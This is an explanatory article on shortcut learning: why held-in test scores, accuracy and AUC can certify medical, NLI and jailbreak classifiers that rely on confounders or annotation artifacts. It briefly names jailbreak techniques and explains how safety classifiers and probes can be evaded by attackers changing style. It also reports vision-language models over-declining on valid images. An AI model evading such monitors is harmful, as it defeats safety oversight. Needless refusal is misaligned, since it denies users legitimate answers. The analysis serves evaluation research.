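# How a high safety score can certify a model that learned the wrong concept

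## What a test score measures and what it means to learn the wrong concept

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. For example, it might label an X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", or a message to a chatbot "harmful" or "harmless". Most of the classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which learn to sort from labelled examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Their developers then report a score on examples the network did not see during training. A model's headline metric is the single summary score that people use to report and judge its performance.

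That score can be high for the wrong reason. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from American hospital systems. They also trained a network to identify the hospital system an X-ray came from, and it did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two largest sources, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital. In the Mount Sinai collection, 34.2% of X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% in the NIH collection. A pneumonia detector trained on both collections could therefore do fairly well by recognising the hospital and guessing accordingly.

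The intended concept is the property that the developers want the model to detect, which in this example is pneumonia. A shortcut is a different property that agrees with the intended concept on most of the training data and that a model can use instead. The hospital can serve as a shortcut because it is a confounder, a factor linked both to the label and to how the input looks (through scanners, image processing and the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient). A confounder can be present in the data without any model using it, so the claim that a model has learned a shortcut needs separate evidence about what drives its answers.

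### Training, tuning and test data

Developers usually divide their labelled examples into three parts. They use the training set to adjust the network's parameters, the millions of internal numbers that determine its output. They use the tuning set to make choices such as when to stop training. They keep the test set aside until the end to estimate how the finished model will do on new cases. Zech and colleagues, for instance, put 70% of the NIH and Mount Sinai patients into training, 10% into tuning and 20% into testing. Many papers call the tuning set a "validation" set. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, advise against the word because medical readers may take it to mean that someone has confirmed that the model is valid.

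Researchers usually split data into training and test sets at random. This way the two sets differ only by chance, so the test score is a fair estimate of performance on further examples of the same kind. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.

Splitting a dataset at random gives the test set the same patterns as the training set, including unwanted ones. If a third of the Mount Sinai X-rays in the training set show pneumonia, about a third of those in the test set will too, and the images will have the same markers in their corners. Such a test set is held-in, meaning that the model has not seen the examples but they come from the same sources as its training data. Papers often call it "held-out" because the developers held the examples out of training, and the CLAIM checklist calls this internal testing. A new-source test uses data from a hospital,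 dataset or other source that contributed nothing to training. CLAIM calls this external testing.

### Accuracy, recall, false-positive rate and AUC

Suppose that a classifier examines 1,000 X-rays, of which 100 show pneumonia, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No pneumonia | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, here (80 + 810) / 1,000, or 89%. Recall is the share of real positives that it flags, here 80 / 100, or 80%. Medical papers call this sensitivity, and security papers call it the true-positive rate. The false-positive rate is the share of real negatives that it flags, here 90 / 900, or 10%. Accuracy is the easiest of these to misread, because a program that never flagged anything would have a recall of zero but an accuracy of 90% on these X-rays, one percentage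 point higher than the classifier in the table.

Recall and the false-positive rate both depend on a threshold. A neural network usually returns a number, such as 0.73, and someone has to decide how high that number must be for the system to flag a case. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also produces more false alarms. Zech and colleagues set theirs to reach 95% recall, as a screening programme might. At that setting, their NIH-trained network flagged about three quarters of the NIH test X-rays that had no pneumonia label, and its accuracy was only 25.5%.

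AUC (area under the curve) doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Equivalently, AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. For example, two X-rays with pneumonia might score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The positive scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one positive and one negative (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

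AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, so it can be high even when a detector works badly at the one threshold that matters. For example, a detector of malicious prompts might score 95% of harmless prompts below every attack and the other 5% above every attack. Its AUC is 0.95. But an operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless prompts has to set the threshold inside that top 5%, above all the attacks, so the detector catches none of them. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four real detectors against twelve families of attack and found milder cases of this problem, with high AUC but low recall at a strict false-positive limit. The paper recommends reporting recall for each family at a stated low false-positive rate, with AUC as a supplement.

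All of these numbers come from comparing outputs with labels. Two networks that give identical outputs on a test set get identical scores, even if one responds to the lungs and the other to the hospital.

### Memorising, shortcuts and leakage

People often call any model that disappoints in use "overfitted". An ordinary test exposes at least one such failure, memorising, very well. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, with random ones, so that there was nothing to learn. A standard image network still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but it scored 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing would give. The same network trained on the true labels also reached 100% in training, but scored about 86% on the test set. *Memorization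 in image classification* (2026) helps explain why memorised answers are of no use on new examples. It found that networks that had perfectly memorised the same random labels still differed substantially from one another on images they had not seen.

A shortcut is harder to catch because it also works on new examples from the same sources as the training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it fell to random guessing, because it had learned where the objects were instead of what shape they had. The network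 had no way to infer from the training pictures that the people who built the task meant it to use shape.

The usual precautions against memorising do little to stop a model from learning a shortcut. Zech and colleagues took the standard safeguard of stopping training when performance on the tuning set stopped improving, and they calculated every result on X-rays the networks had not seen. They point out that failing to generalise to other hospitals is different from traditional overfitting.

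Leakage also inflates a score, by letting the test items, or something very close to them, into the training data. The simplest cause is duplicates in the dataset, which a random split spreads across the training and test sets. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, also describe a study of tissue images that had different images of the same patients in both sets. The study was about predicting gene mutations in new patients, but the model was tested partly on patients it had been trained on. Zech and colleagues guarded against this by keeping all of a patient's X-rays in the same part of the NIH and Mount Sinai data.

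Kapoor and Narayanan use "leakage" more broadly, to include any test set that does not represent the population a claim is about, and the pneumonia study is one of their examples. The narrower meaning, test material reaching the training set, is more useful here because it separates failures that have different remedies. If a developer tests the model on X-rays from new patients at the same hospitals, a score inflated by leakage will fall, but a score that depends on recognising the hospital will not. That score will fall only on data from elsewhere or on examples built to test for this problem.

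### Three tasks

The documented cases come mostly from three fields, and the first is diagnosis from medical images. A network takes an X-ray, a scan or a photograph of the skin and returns a probability that some condition is present. Software extracted the labels for the largest collections, such as the 112,120 NIH X-rays, from radiologists' existing reports, so a label can reflect a hospital's reporting habits as well as the state of a patient's lungs. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, list several shortcuts found in such data, including pen marks on the skin near a lesion, the position of patients with COVID-19, and the chest drain in X-rays of a collapsed lung. Doctors insert the drain to treat the condition, so a network that relies on drains will mostly find patients who have already been diagnosed.

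Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails, contradicts or leaves open another, the hypothesis. Researchers use it to test whether a system can represent the meaning of sentences. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), with about 570,000 pairs. Their instructions to the people who wrote it give an example of each label for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field":

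- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral, meaning that the premise leaves the matter open: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

The intended concept is a relation between two sentences, so a system should need both to answer. About 2,500 online workers wrote the hypotheses by reading a photo caption and writing one sentence for each label. Bowman and colleagues put each caption in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, which prevents one kind of leakage. The test set is still held-in, because workers wrote its hypotheses in the same exercise and under the same instructions as those in the training set.

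The third task is to detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a language model's safety training so that it answers a request it would otherwise refuse. An attacker may wrap the request in a role-play, translate it into a language such as Zulu or append a string of odd characters. A jailbreak classifier flags prompts or responses as harmful or as jailbreak attempts. The concept it is meant to learn is harmful intent, whatever the wording. Developers commonly train such classifiers on many datasets pooled together. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) pools 18 datasets containing 105,000 examples, including attacks, ordinary questions to chatbots and emails from the energy company Enron. The standard test, as Fomin describes it, takes its examples from the same datasets as the training data, so it is also held-in.

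One of the two main designs for jailbreak classifiers is the guard model, which reads text. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one from Meta, a seven-billion-parameter language model that receives a conversation and a list of forbidden categories. It writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the conversation is unsafe, lists the categories violated. Its developers randomly split their own 13,997 labelled examples 3:1 between training and evaluation, and also tested the model on two public benchmarks. *UniGuard* (2026) lists Qwen3Guard and a later version of Meta's model, Llama Guard 3, among the widely used guard models.

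A probe works on activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes a text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the simplest type in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the probe multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds up the results. It then averages these sums over the whole text and flags the text if the average passes a threshold. The language model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little cost, whereas a second language model that reads every conversation can double the total cost. Google has deployed probes in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. But activations also carry information about the format and source of a text, and a probe can learn to use that instead of detecting harmful intent.

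In a safety case, developers set out their reasons and evidence for believing that people can use a system safely for a particular purpose. For example, a company may argue that its language model is safe to release because a jailbreak classifier will stop most dangerous requests. The natural evidence that the classifier will do this is its test score.

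## Theory: why a held-in test cannot tell the concept from a shortcut

A network that recognises the hospital instead of the disease can still score well, and a little algebra shows how well. Let c stand for the right answer under the intended concept, s for the answer that the shortcut gives, and Q for the population that supplies the test cases. A model that always answers s is right whenever s and c coincide. If the labels are correct, then:

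accuracy of s on Q = 1 − P_Q(s ≠ c)

Here P_Q(s ≠ c) is the probability that the shortcut and the concept give different answers on a random case from Q, and it is the only property of the model in the formula.

Similar reasoning applies to any two models, f and g. Where they give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so the case counts equally towards both scores. Only the cases on which they disagree can pull the scores apart:

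difference in accuracy between f and g ≤ P_Q(f ≠ g)

The difference is often much smaller than this limit, because some disagreements favour f, others favour g, and they cancel out.

### A worked example

Suppose that a shortcut agrees with the concept on 99% of held-in cases but only 60% of cases in use. A model that relies entirely on the shortcut will get about 9,900 items right on a held-in test of 10,000. The usual 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 0.99 ± 1.96 × √(0.99 × 0.01 / 10,000), or 98.8% to 99.2%. This interval correctly describes accuracy on held-in data, but in use the model will be right only 60% of the time.

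Only about 100 of the 10,000 items are informative, meaning that the shortcut and the concept give different answers. A model that tracks the concept but makes random mistakes on 1% of cases also scores 99%, the same as the shortcut model. The two models disagree on about 198 items, and each is right on about 99 of them. Someone who knew which items were informative could immediately tell the models apart, because the shortcut model would get none of them right and the other would get about 99. But picking out those items requires already suspecting the shortcut.

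Collecting more test items does not help:

| Held-in test items | Informative items | 95% interval for the shortcut model | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 98.4% to 99.6% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 98.8% to 99.2% | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 98.98% to 99.02% | 60% |

The interval closes in on 99%, which is the wrong quantity. The share of informative items stays at 1%.

### More data of the same kind

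If the shortcut and the concept agree on every held-in case, no test item can show which one the model learned. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) built an example of this from images of three handwritten digits, in which the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit. Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on held-in images. When the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks' answers differed from labels based on shape for 26% of the edits, and from labels based on hue equally often.

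They also prove a general lower limit on the error rate. Suppose two explanations fit everything observed so far but give different answers on a share d of the possible edits. On each of those edits, any answer a learner gives is wrong under at least one of the explanations, so under one of them its error rate on edits is at least d/2. More data can reduce this limit only by including a combination of features that has not yet occurred, so the limit remains if the process that generates the data never produces such a combination.

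Whether a test can tell the concept from a shortcut therefore depends on which kinds of item it contains. In *Beyond Local Accuracy*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote seven simple programs to answer logic questions. Only one had the property they wanted to test for, which was that it changed its answer when, and only when, an edit changed the correct answer. All seven gave identical answers to the original questions. The full test had 36 combinations of edit and answer format, but two well-chosen ones were enough to single out the right program. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to tests of whether a language model is aligned. The problem is harder there because the model's behaviour under evaluation helps determine what evaluators can observe.

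A held-in test can even favour the shortcut. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a simple linear model that weights each feature by the logarithm of its odds of being right. If the visible signs of a disease point to the right label in 90% of training cases and a shortcut does so in 95%, their weights are about 2.2 and 2.9, and the model follows the shortcut whenever the two disagree. It scores 95%, while a model using only the signs of disease would score 90%, so a developer choosing by score would pick the model that follows the shortcut.

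### Underspecification

Training may not produce a model that tracks the concept, even when such a model would score just as well as one that uses a shortcut. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors with equally strong held-in scores. Arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that set the network's starting parameters, may affect which predictor the developer gets.

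One of their introductory examples is a simple model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate and the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, which is the transmission rate minus one divided by the number of days. A transmission rate of 0.4 with five days gives the same growth rate as 0.3 with ten. Pairs that fit the early data equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

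They then looked for the same effect in a system designed for real clinics, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies on the same images, from the United States and India, changing only the random starting values in the last stage of training. They tested the copies on 3,712 images from camera types used in training and 287 from a type that was not. The AUC varied more from copy to copy on the new camera type. If the true spread had been the same on both sets, a difference this large would have arisen by chance less than 1% of the time (one-sided p = 0.007). They also compared calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on all four familiar camera types but markedly different calibration on the new one.

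The experiment used only ten copies and 287 images, although the statistical test allowed for the smaller sample. It shows that the familiar images left the copies' behaviour on the new camera partly to chance, but it doesn't identify the visual feature each copy relied on. If the training data had forced every copy to use the same shortcut, the copies should have failed in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues treat forced shortcuts as a separate problem, and give the example of surgical ink around suspicious skin lesions. The ink reflects a doctor's judgement, which may draw on information missing from the photograph, so a model must use the ink to get the best possible held-in score.

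Models with equal scores can also disagree often. The same researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image network, which all scored close to 75.9% on ordinary test photographs. Pairs of copies disagreed 24.5% of the time on photographs from 113 categories, and 50.9% of the time on a harder collection showing objects from the same categories in unusual settings and positions. Identically trained copies of the language model BERT varied similarly on tests aimed at specific shortcuts.

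In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) produced such differences deliberately by penalising models for responding to the same features of an image. Three of their models gave the same answers to most questions about a set of pictures but relied on different parts of the pictures. They conclude that we cannot use held-in performance to choose a model for other conditions without further assumptions.

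Randomness in training also limits comparisons between methods. When comparing two medical-imaging methods, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) accounts for both sampling error, which shrinks as the test set grows, and variation between training runs, which does not. If each method's score has a standard deviation of about one percentage point across runs, this variation alone gives the difference a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a one-point lead is unreliable however large the test set. The one-point estimate comes from datasets of a few hundred cases, and Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation on larger ones.

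### Single words and competency problems

In language data, researchers can look for possible shortcuts before training any model. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) claims that, in a task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious. The word "amazing" is common in favourable film reviews, but it can also appear in sarcastic or negated sentences, and a competent reader judges the whole sentence. The paper defines a competency problem as one in which no feature by itself changes the probability of any label. If favourable and unfavourable reviews were equally common, half the reviews containing "amazing" would then be favourable.

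Real datasets depart from this ideal because the people who write and select the examples leave annotation artifacts, which are patterns that give the label away. Gardner and colleagues model this process as a writer who draws examples from an ideal dataset but, with probability r, discards one that pairs a certain word with a certain label. Among the remaining examples with that word, the share with the other label rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − r), which is 52.6% when r is 0.1.

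Their test asks whether a word's share is too far from the ideal to be chance:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here p̂ is the observed share of the word's appearances that carry the label, p₀ is the share expected without bias, and n is the number of appearances. With two labels, a word counts as an artifact if p̂ exceeds 1/2 + z*/(2√n), where z* is the chosen cut-off. When they tested the 28,000 words in the SNLI sentence pairs, Gardner and colleagues used a very strict significance level to avoid false alarms, which works out at a z* of about 5. (SNLI has three labels, so p₀ is 1/3 there.)

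The formula explains why larger datasets reveal more artifacts. For the word with a share of 52.6%, z is about 1.7 if the word appears 1,000 times, which could easily be due to chance, and about 5.3 if it appears 10,000 times, which passes even the strict cut-off. The writers' bias is the same in both cases, but the larger sample can reveal a smaller bias. Collecting more examples in the same way does not reduce the bias, and a held-in test set will share it.

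In SNLI, the test flagged far more words than earlier methods, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "to" (linked to the neutral label) and "there" and "near" (linked to entailment). To see whether models use such links, the researchers gave a trained model single words on their own. For the 50 words most strongly linked to entailment, the model assigned that label a probability 14.7 percentage points higher on average than for the 50 words least linked to it. The gap was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

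Several researchers object that some single-word correlations are legitimate evidence. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) considers the sentence "the pizza was amazing" in a dataset whose reviewers happen to like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with praise. Replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses the sentiment, but replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change it. The link with "pizza" is also less likely to hold elsewhere, because other reviewers may dislike pizza but are unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult. Eisenstein adds that individual words would be wholly uninformative only if negated and plain phrases were perfectly balanced, a requirement that even data with no bias in any ordinary sense would fail.

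The word "not" is a harder case, because SNLI's writers overused it in contradictions but it also changes what a sentence means. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) calls such a word necessary but not sufficient for determining the label. Without seeing the "not" in "The differential will not grow", nobody could tell whether the sentence contradicts a premise about growth. A good model should therefore use the word without relying on it alone.

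Developers also cannot rule out shortcuts by balancing how often each word appears with each label. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example training set of four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Every word appears equally often with each label, but a model can still memorise the pairs and then misjudge "not very good". Balancing every combination of words as well would leave the model nothing to learn.

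There is little conflict here once the goal is fixed. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful to a system meant only to classify film reviews accurately. Their statistical test lists suspect features, and someone who knows the task has to decide which of them would mislead a model in use.

### Models that ignore the image

A model can also take a shortcut by ignoring half of its input. A vision-language model takes an image and a question and returns an answer in words. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a model can come close to the lowest possible training loss without using the image. The loss is the standard penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability.

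The best possible model gives each answer its true probability given the question and the image. Its average loss equals the uncertainty that remains once both are known, written H(A | Q, V), where A is the answer, Q now stands for the question and V for the image. The best model that ignores the image gives each answer its true probability given the question alone, and its loss is H(A | Q). The gap between them is:

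H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

This quantity, the conditional mutual information, measures how much the image reveals about the answer to someone who already knows the question. A model can therefore ignore the image with little loss in performance only if the wording of the questions largely predicts the answers. For yes/no questions that the image always settles, the gap is about 0.08 bits per question if the wording alone makes one answer 99% likely, and one bit if it makes both answers equally likely.

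Ahmed and colleagues say that more data from the same distribution cannot separate the two models. That is strictly true only when the gap is zero. When the gap is small, enough data could reveal it, but using the image still lowers the loss only slightly. Real data vary widely in how often they meet the condition. Across the ten subject areas that Ahmed and colleagues studied, seeing the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points.

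The researchers then added training examples that paired questions with blank or wrong images, and trained the models to decline to answer them. This did change the models' behaviour. Across 15 training runs, the rate at which models answered as if they had a valid image fell from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%. But the models also sometimes declined when the image was valid. In four runs of one model, this happened for 3.5% to 25% of valid images.

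### Is a shortcut harmless if it works wherever the model is used?

One objection is that a shortcut doesn't matter if it works wherever people use the model. This is true at least for accuracy, since if the shortcut agrees with the concept on 99% of cases in use, the model will be right on 99% of them. Alavi defines shortcuts as features that predict the label in training but not under the conditions of use, so a feature that remained reliable would not count as one.

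D'Amour and colleagues make a similar concession about a system that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. They trained 15 versions on data from 703,782 patients, with similar held-in scores. Then they shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell by different amounts in different versions, so the models had relied partly on when and how staff ordered tests. The researchers say that whether this is a problem depends on how stable those habits are where the hospital uses the model, which a held-in test does not measure. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the times scored just as well.

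Using the model can itself break the link between the shortcut and the concept. Surgical ink helps a skin-cancer classifier only if a doctor has already marked the lesion, which defeats the purpose if the classifier is supposed to help the doctor decide. In jailbreak detection, attackers choose the inputs, so if a classifier relies on the style of past attacks, they can write in another style. A weakness that affected 1% of test prompts may then affect most of the next attacks.

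A high average score in use may not be enough either. A network that detects collapsed lungs by the presence of a chest drain could be right about most X-rays and still miss untreated patients, who have no drain and most need a diagnosis. So the reply holds only if there is evidence that the shortcut keeps working in use, including on the cases that matter most.

### The same limit on new-source tests

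A new-source test replaces Q with the population of another hospital or dataset, but the formula stays the same. If the shortcut in the worked example agrees with the concept on 98% of cases at a second hospital, the model will score 98% there and may still fall to 60% at a third. Testing at the second hospital reveals the shortcut only if it agrees with the concept less often there. Confounders can carry over from one source to another, as some did between datasets of COVID-19 X-rays.

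Developers can instead look for cases on which rival explanations of a model's behaviour disagree. Khanzadeh and colleagues automated this for their digit images. Their procedure picks an edit for which the remaining explanations predict different results, discards those that the result contradicts, and stops when no permitted edit can distinguish the rest. It needed 13.6 edits per image on average. The guarantee holds only if the true explanation was on the initial list. When a network bypassed an internal component that every listed explanation relied on, some guarantees were invalid without warning. Testing 20 more random edits exposed 69% of these. Similarly, Alavi's method for certifying a model gives no assurance about shortcuts outside the kinds of edit that the developer has tried.

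## Experiments that remove part of the input

If a task needs two pieces of information, a system that receives only one should do little better than guessing. Researchers can therefore look for shortcuts by withholding one piece and measuring how far the score drops. In NLI they usually hide the premise, and with questions about medical images they hide the image.

Researchers can remove part of the input before training or only at test time. In the first case, they train a new model from scratch on the reduced examples and test it on reduced examples. This is called a partial-input baseline, and a high score means that the remaining input is enough to predict many of the labels. In the second case, they take a finished model and remove part of its input only when testing it. This measures what that model can do without the missing part, although its answers may also change because the input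 no longer resembles its training data. In both cases, the score should be compared with chance or with the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common label.

### Guessing the label without the premise

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier that received each hypothesis without its premise, as a bag of words and adjacent word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

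They also tried MultiNLI, a later dataset whose premises come from sources such as fiction, letters and telephone conversations. The classifier scored 53.9% on genres in its training data and 52.3% on genres outside it, with majority baselines of about 35%. The change of genre made little difference, probably because workers wrote all the hypotheses under the same kind of instructions.

The clues come from the habits of workers who had to write three sentences for every premise. One premise in SNLI is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." For entailment, the worker wrote that there were "at least three people" on the dock, which leaves out their sex and exact number. For the neutral sentence, the worker added that she sells the sticks "to help provide for her family". For the contradiction, the worker wrote that she is "not taking money" for them.

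Thousands of workers used similar tricks. "Animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" signalled entailment because they generalise from dogs, guitars and beaches. Added details such as "tall", "sad" or "favorite" signalled a neutral sentence. "Nobody" and "no" signalled contradiction. So did "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity in a photograph, and "cat", probably because so many photographs showed dogs. Length was also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words and punctuation marks in total were neutral. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions encouraged some of these habits. The example about two dogs in a field uses "animals" and "outdoors" for entailment and adds a purpose, "to catch a stick", for neutral.

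Each label can still be correct despite this. "The pets are sitting on a couch" does contradict a premise about dogs running through a field. The problem is visible only across many examples. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) found in *HypoNLI* that 85.2% of hypotheses containing the phrase "video games" were contradictions.

To see how much ordinary NLI models benefited from the artifacts, Gururangan and colleagues split the test examples into an easy set, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, and a hard set, which it had not. The best of three leading models scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, but 93.4% on the easy set and 72.7% on the hard one. Liu and colleagues later built a stricter hard set, in which every telltale phrase they had identified pointed to the wrong label. RoBERTa, a stronger language model, scored 75.8% on it and 98.9% on the corresponding easy set. The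 hard examples may also be more difficult for other reasons, so these gaps suggest that the models used the artifacts but don't prove it.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. On six of them, their hypothesis-only model beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label. The gap was largest on SNLI, where the model scored 69.0% and the baseline scored 34.3%. On a dataset about the properties of people and things in a described event, the model scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result for a system that was given both sentences (80.6%).

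The causes differed between datasets. In one, the researchers had made many of the false hypotheses by swapping a word in the premise, which often left them ungrammatical, and the model seems to have picked up on the bad grammar. In the dataset about properties, the model correctly accepted that "experts" were sentient in an event and rejected that "the campaign" was. Those answers reflect real knowledge about the world, although they don't require reading the premise. Poliak and colleagues therefore don't treat every success of the baseline as a defect. They proposed that reports on future datasets include a hypothesis-only baseline, and that developers compare each new NLI model with a version of it that sees only the hypothesis.

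### When language models write the examples

Many developers now have language models write their training and test examples, which is cheaper than paying people. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave three language models the instructions SNLI's workers had received and had them write new hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. They trained hypothesis-only classifiers on each model's version and on the matching part of the original dataset.

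On the human-written hypotheses, a basic word-counting classifier scored 64% and one based on the language model BERT scored 72%. Both did much better on the machine-written versions, with 80% to 92% for word counting and 86% to 96% for BERT. This table gives the BERT classifier's accuracy for each combination of training and test data:

| Trained on hypotheses by | Tested on people's | Llama 2's | Mistral's | GPT-4's |
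|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (SNLI) | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

Accuracy for every combination is well above the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three labels, so the different writers must share some habits. The classifier trained on human hypotheses did better on GPT-4's sentences than on new human ones. GPT-4's writing was also very repetitive. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of its contradictions, over a fifth of them if the three labels were equally common.

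Checking the labels would not have caught this. Proebsting and Poliak read 300 examples from each version and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. The GPT-4 version had the most accurate labels in the comparison, but it was also the easiest to solve without the premise.

### Medical questions without the images

The same experiment works for vision-language models. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six of them on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question combined a short case description with one or more images. These are the results for two of the models:

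| Model | NEJM with images | NEJM without | JAMA with images | JAMA without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |

The models may have reached these numbers without taking a shortcut, because a patient's age, symptoms and history are legitimate evidence, and a good doctor could answer some of the questions from the description. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with images and 37.7% without, where random guessing would score 20%. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without images because it usually declined to answer, which is arguably the better response.

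GPT-5 seems to have relied partly on the answer options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its accuracy without images fell to 20%. They suggest that it had learned which options go with which questions, or had memorised some of the questions, many of which are public. Memorising them would be a form of leakage.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six benchmarks covering radiology, microscopy, general medicine, university subjects and video. It tested four models that were at the frontier in late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Without any images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their original accuracy. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks and was highest for the medical ones.

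This measure overstates the effect because it divides one accuracy by another without allowing for lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions, so a model that scored 70% with images and guessed at random without them would keep 71% of its accuracy. On MedXpertQA-MM, which has 2,000 medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 43.9% without, so it kept 67%. After subtracting the 20% expected by chance from both scores, the figure is about 52%, which is still high for a test of visual understanding.

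Asadi and colleagues also trained a language model, without images, on 100,000 of the about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays in ReXVQA. The model had three billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On a private test set, it outscored all the frontier models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

ReXVQA's test set had been kept private, and the language model was older than the benchmark, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. But the test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so the two sets probably shared many patterns. The model could learn these patterns from 100,000 examples, while the radiologists had no such training. The result therefore tells us little about the radiologists' skill, but it is strong evidence that a model can top this benchmark without looking at an X-ray.

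Some medical benchmarks are harder to answer without the images. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) tested four seven-billion-parameter models on four medical benchmarks and found that very few questions could be answered from the text alone. In *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), removing the images reduced the accuracy of two small models to 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and that of a third from 53.9% to 36.5%.

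A model can score well without the image by using general knowledge or patterns in the benchmark itself. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They split a benchmark's test questions into five parts, trained a text-only model on four parts with the answers, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each part. They then compared its score with its score before this training.

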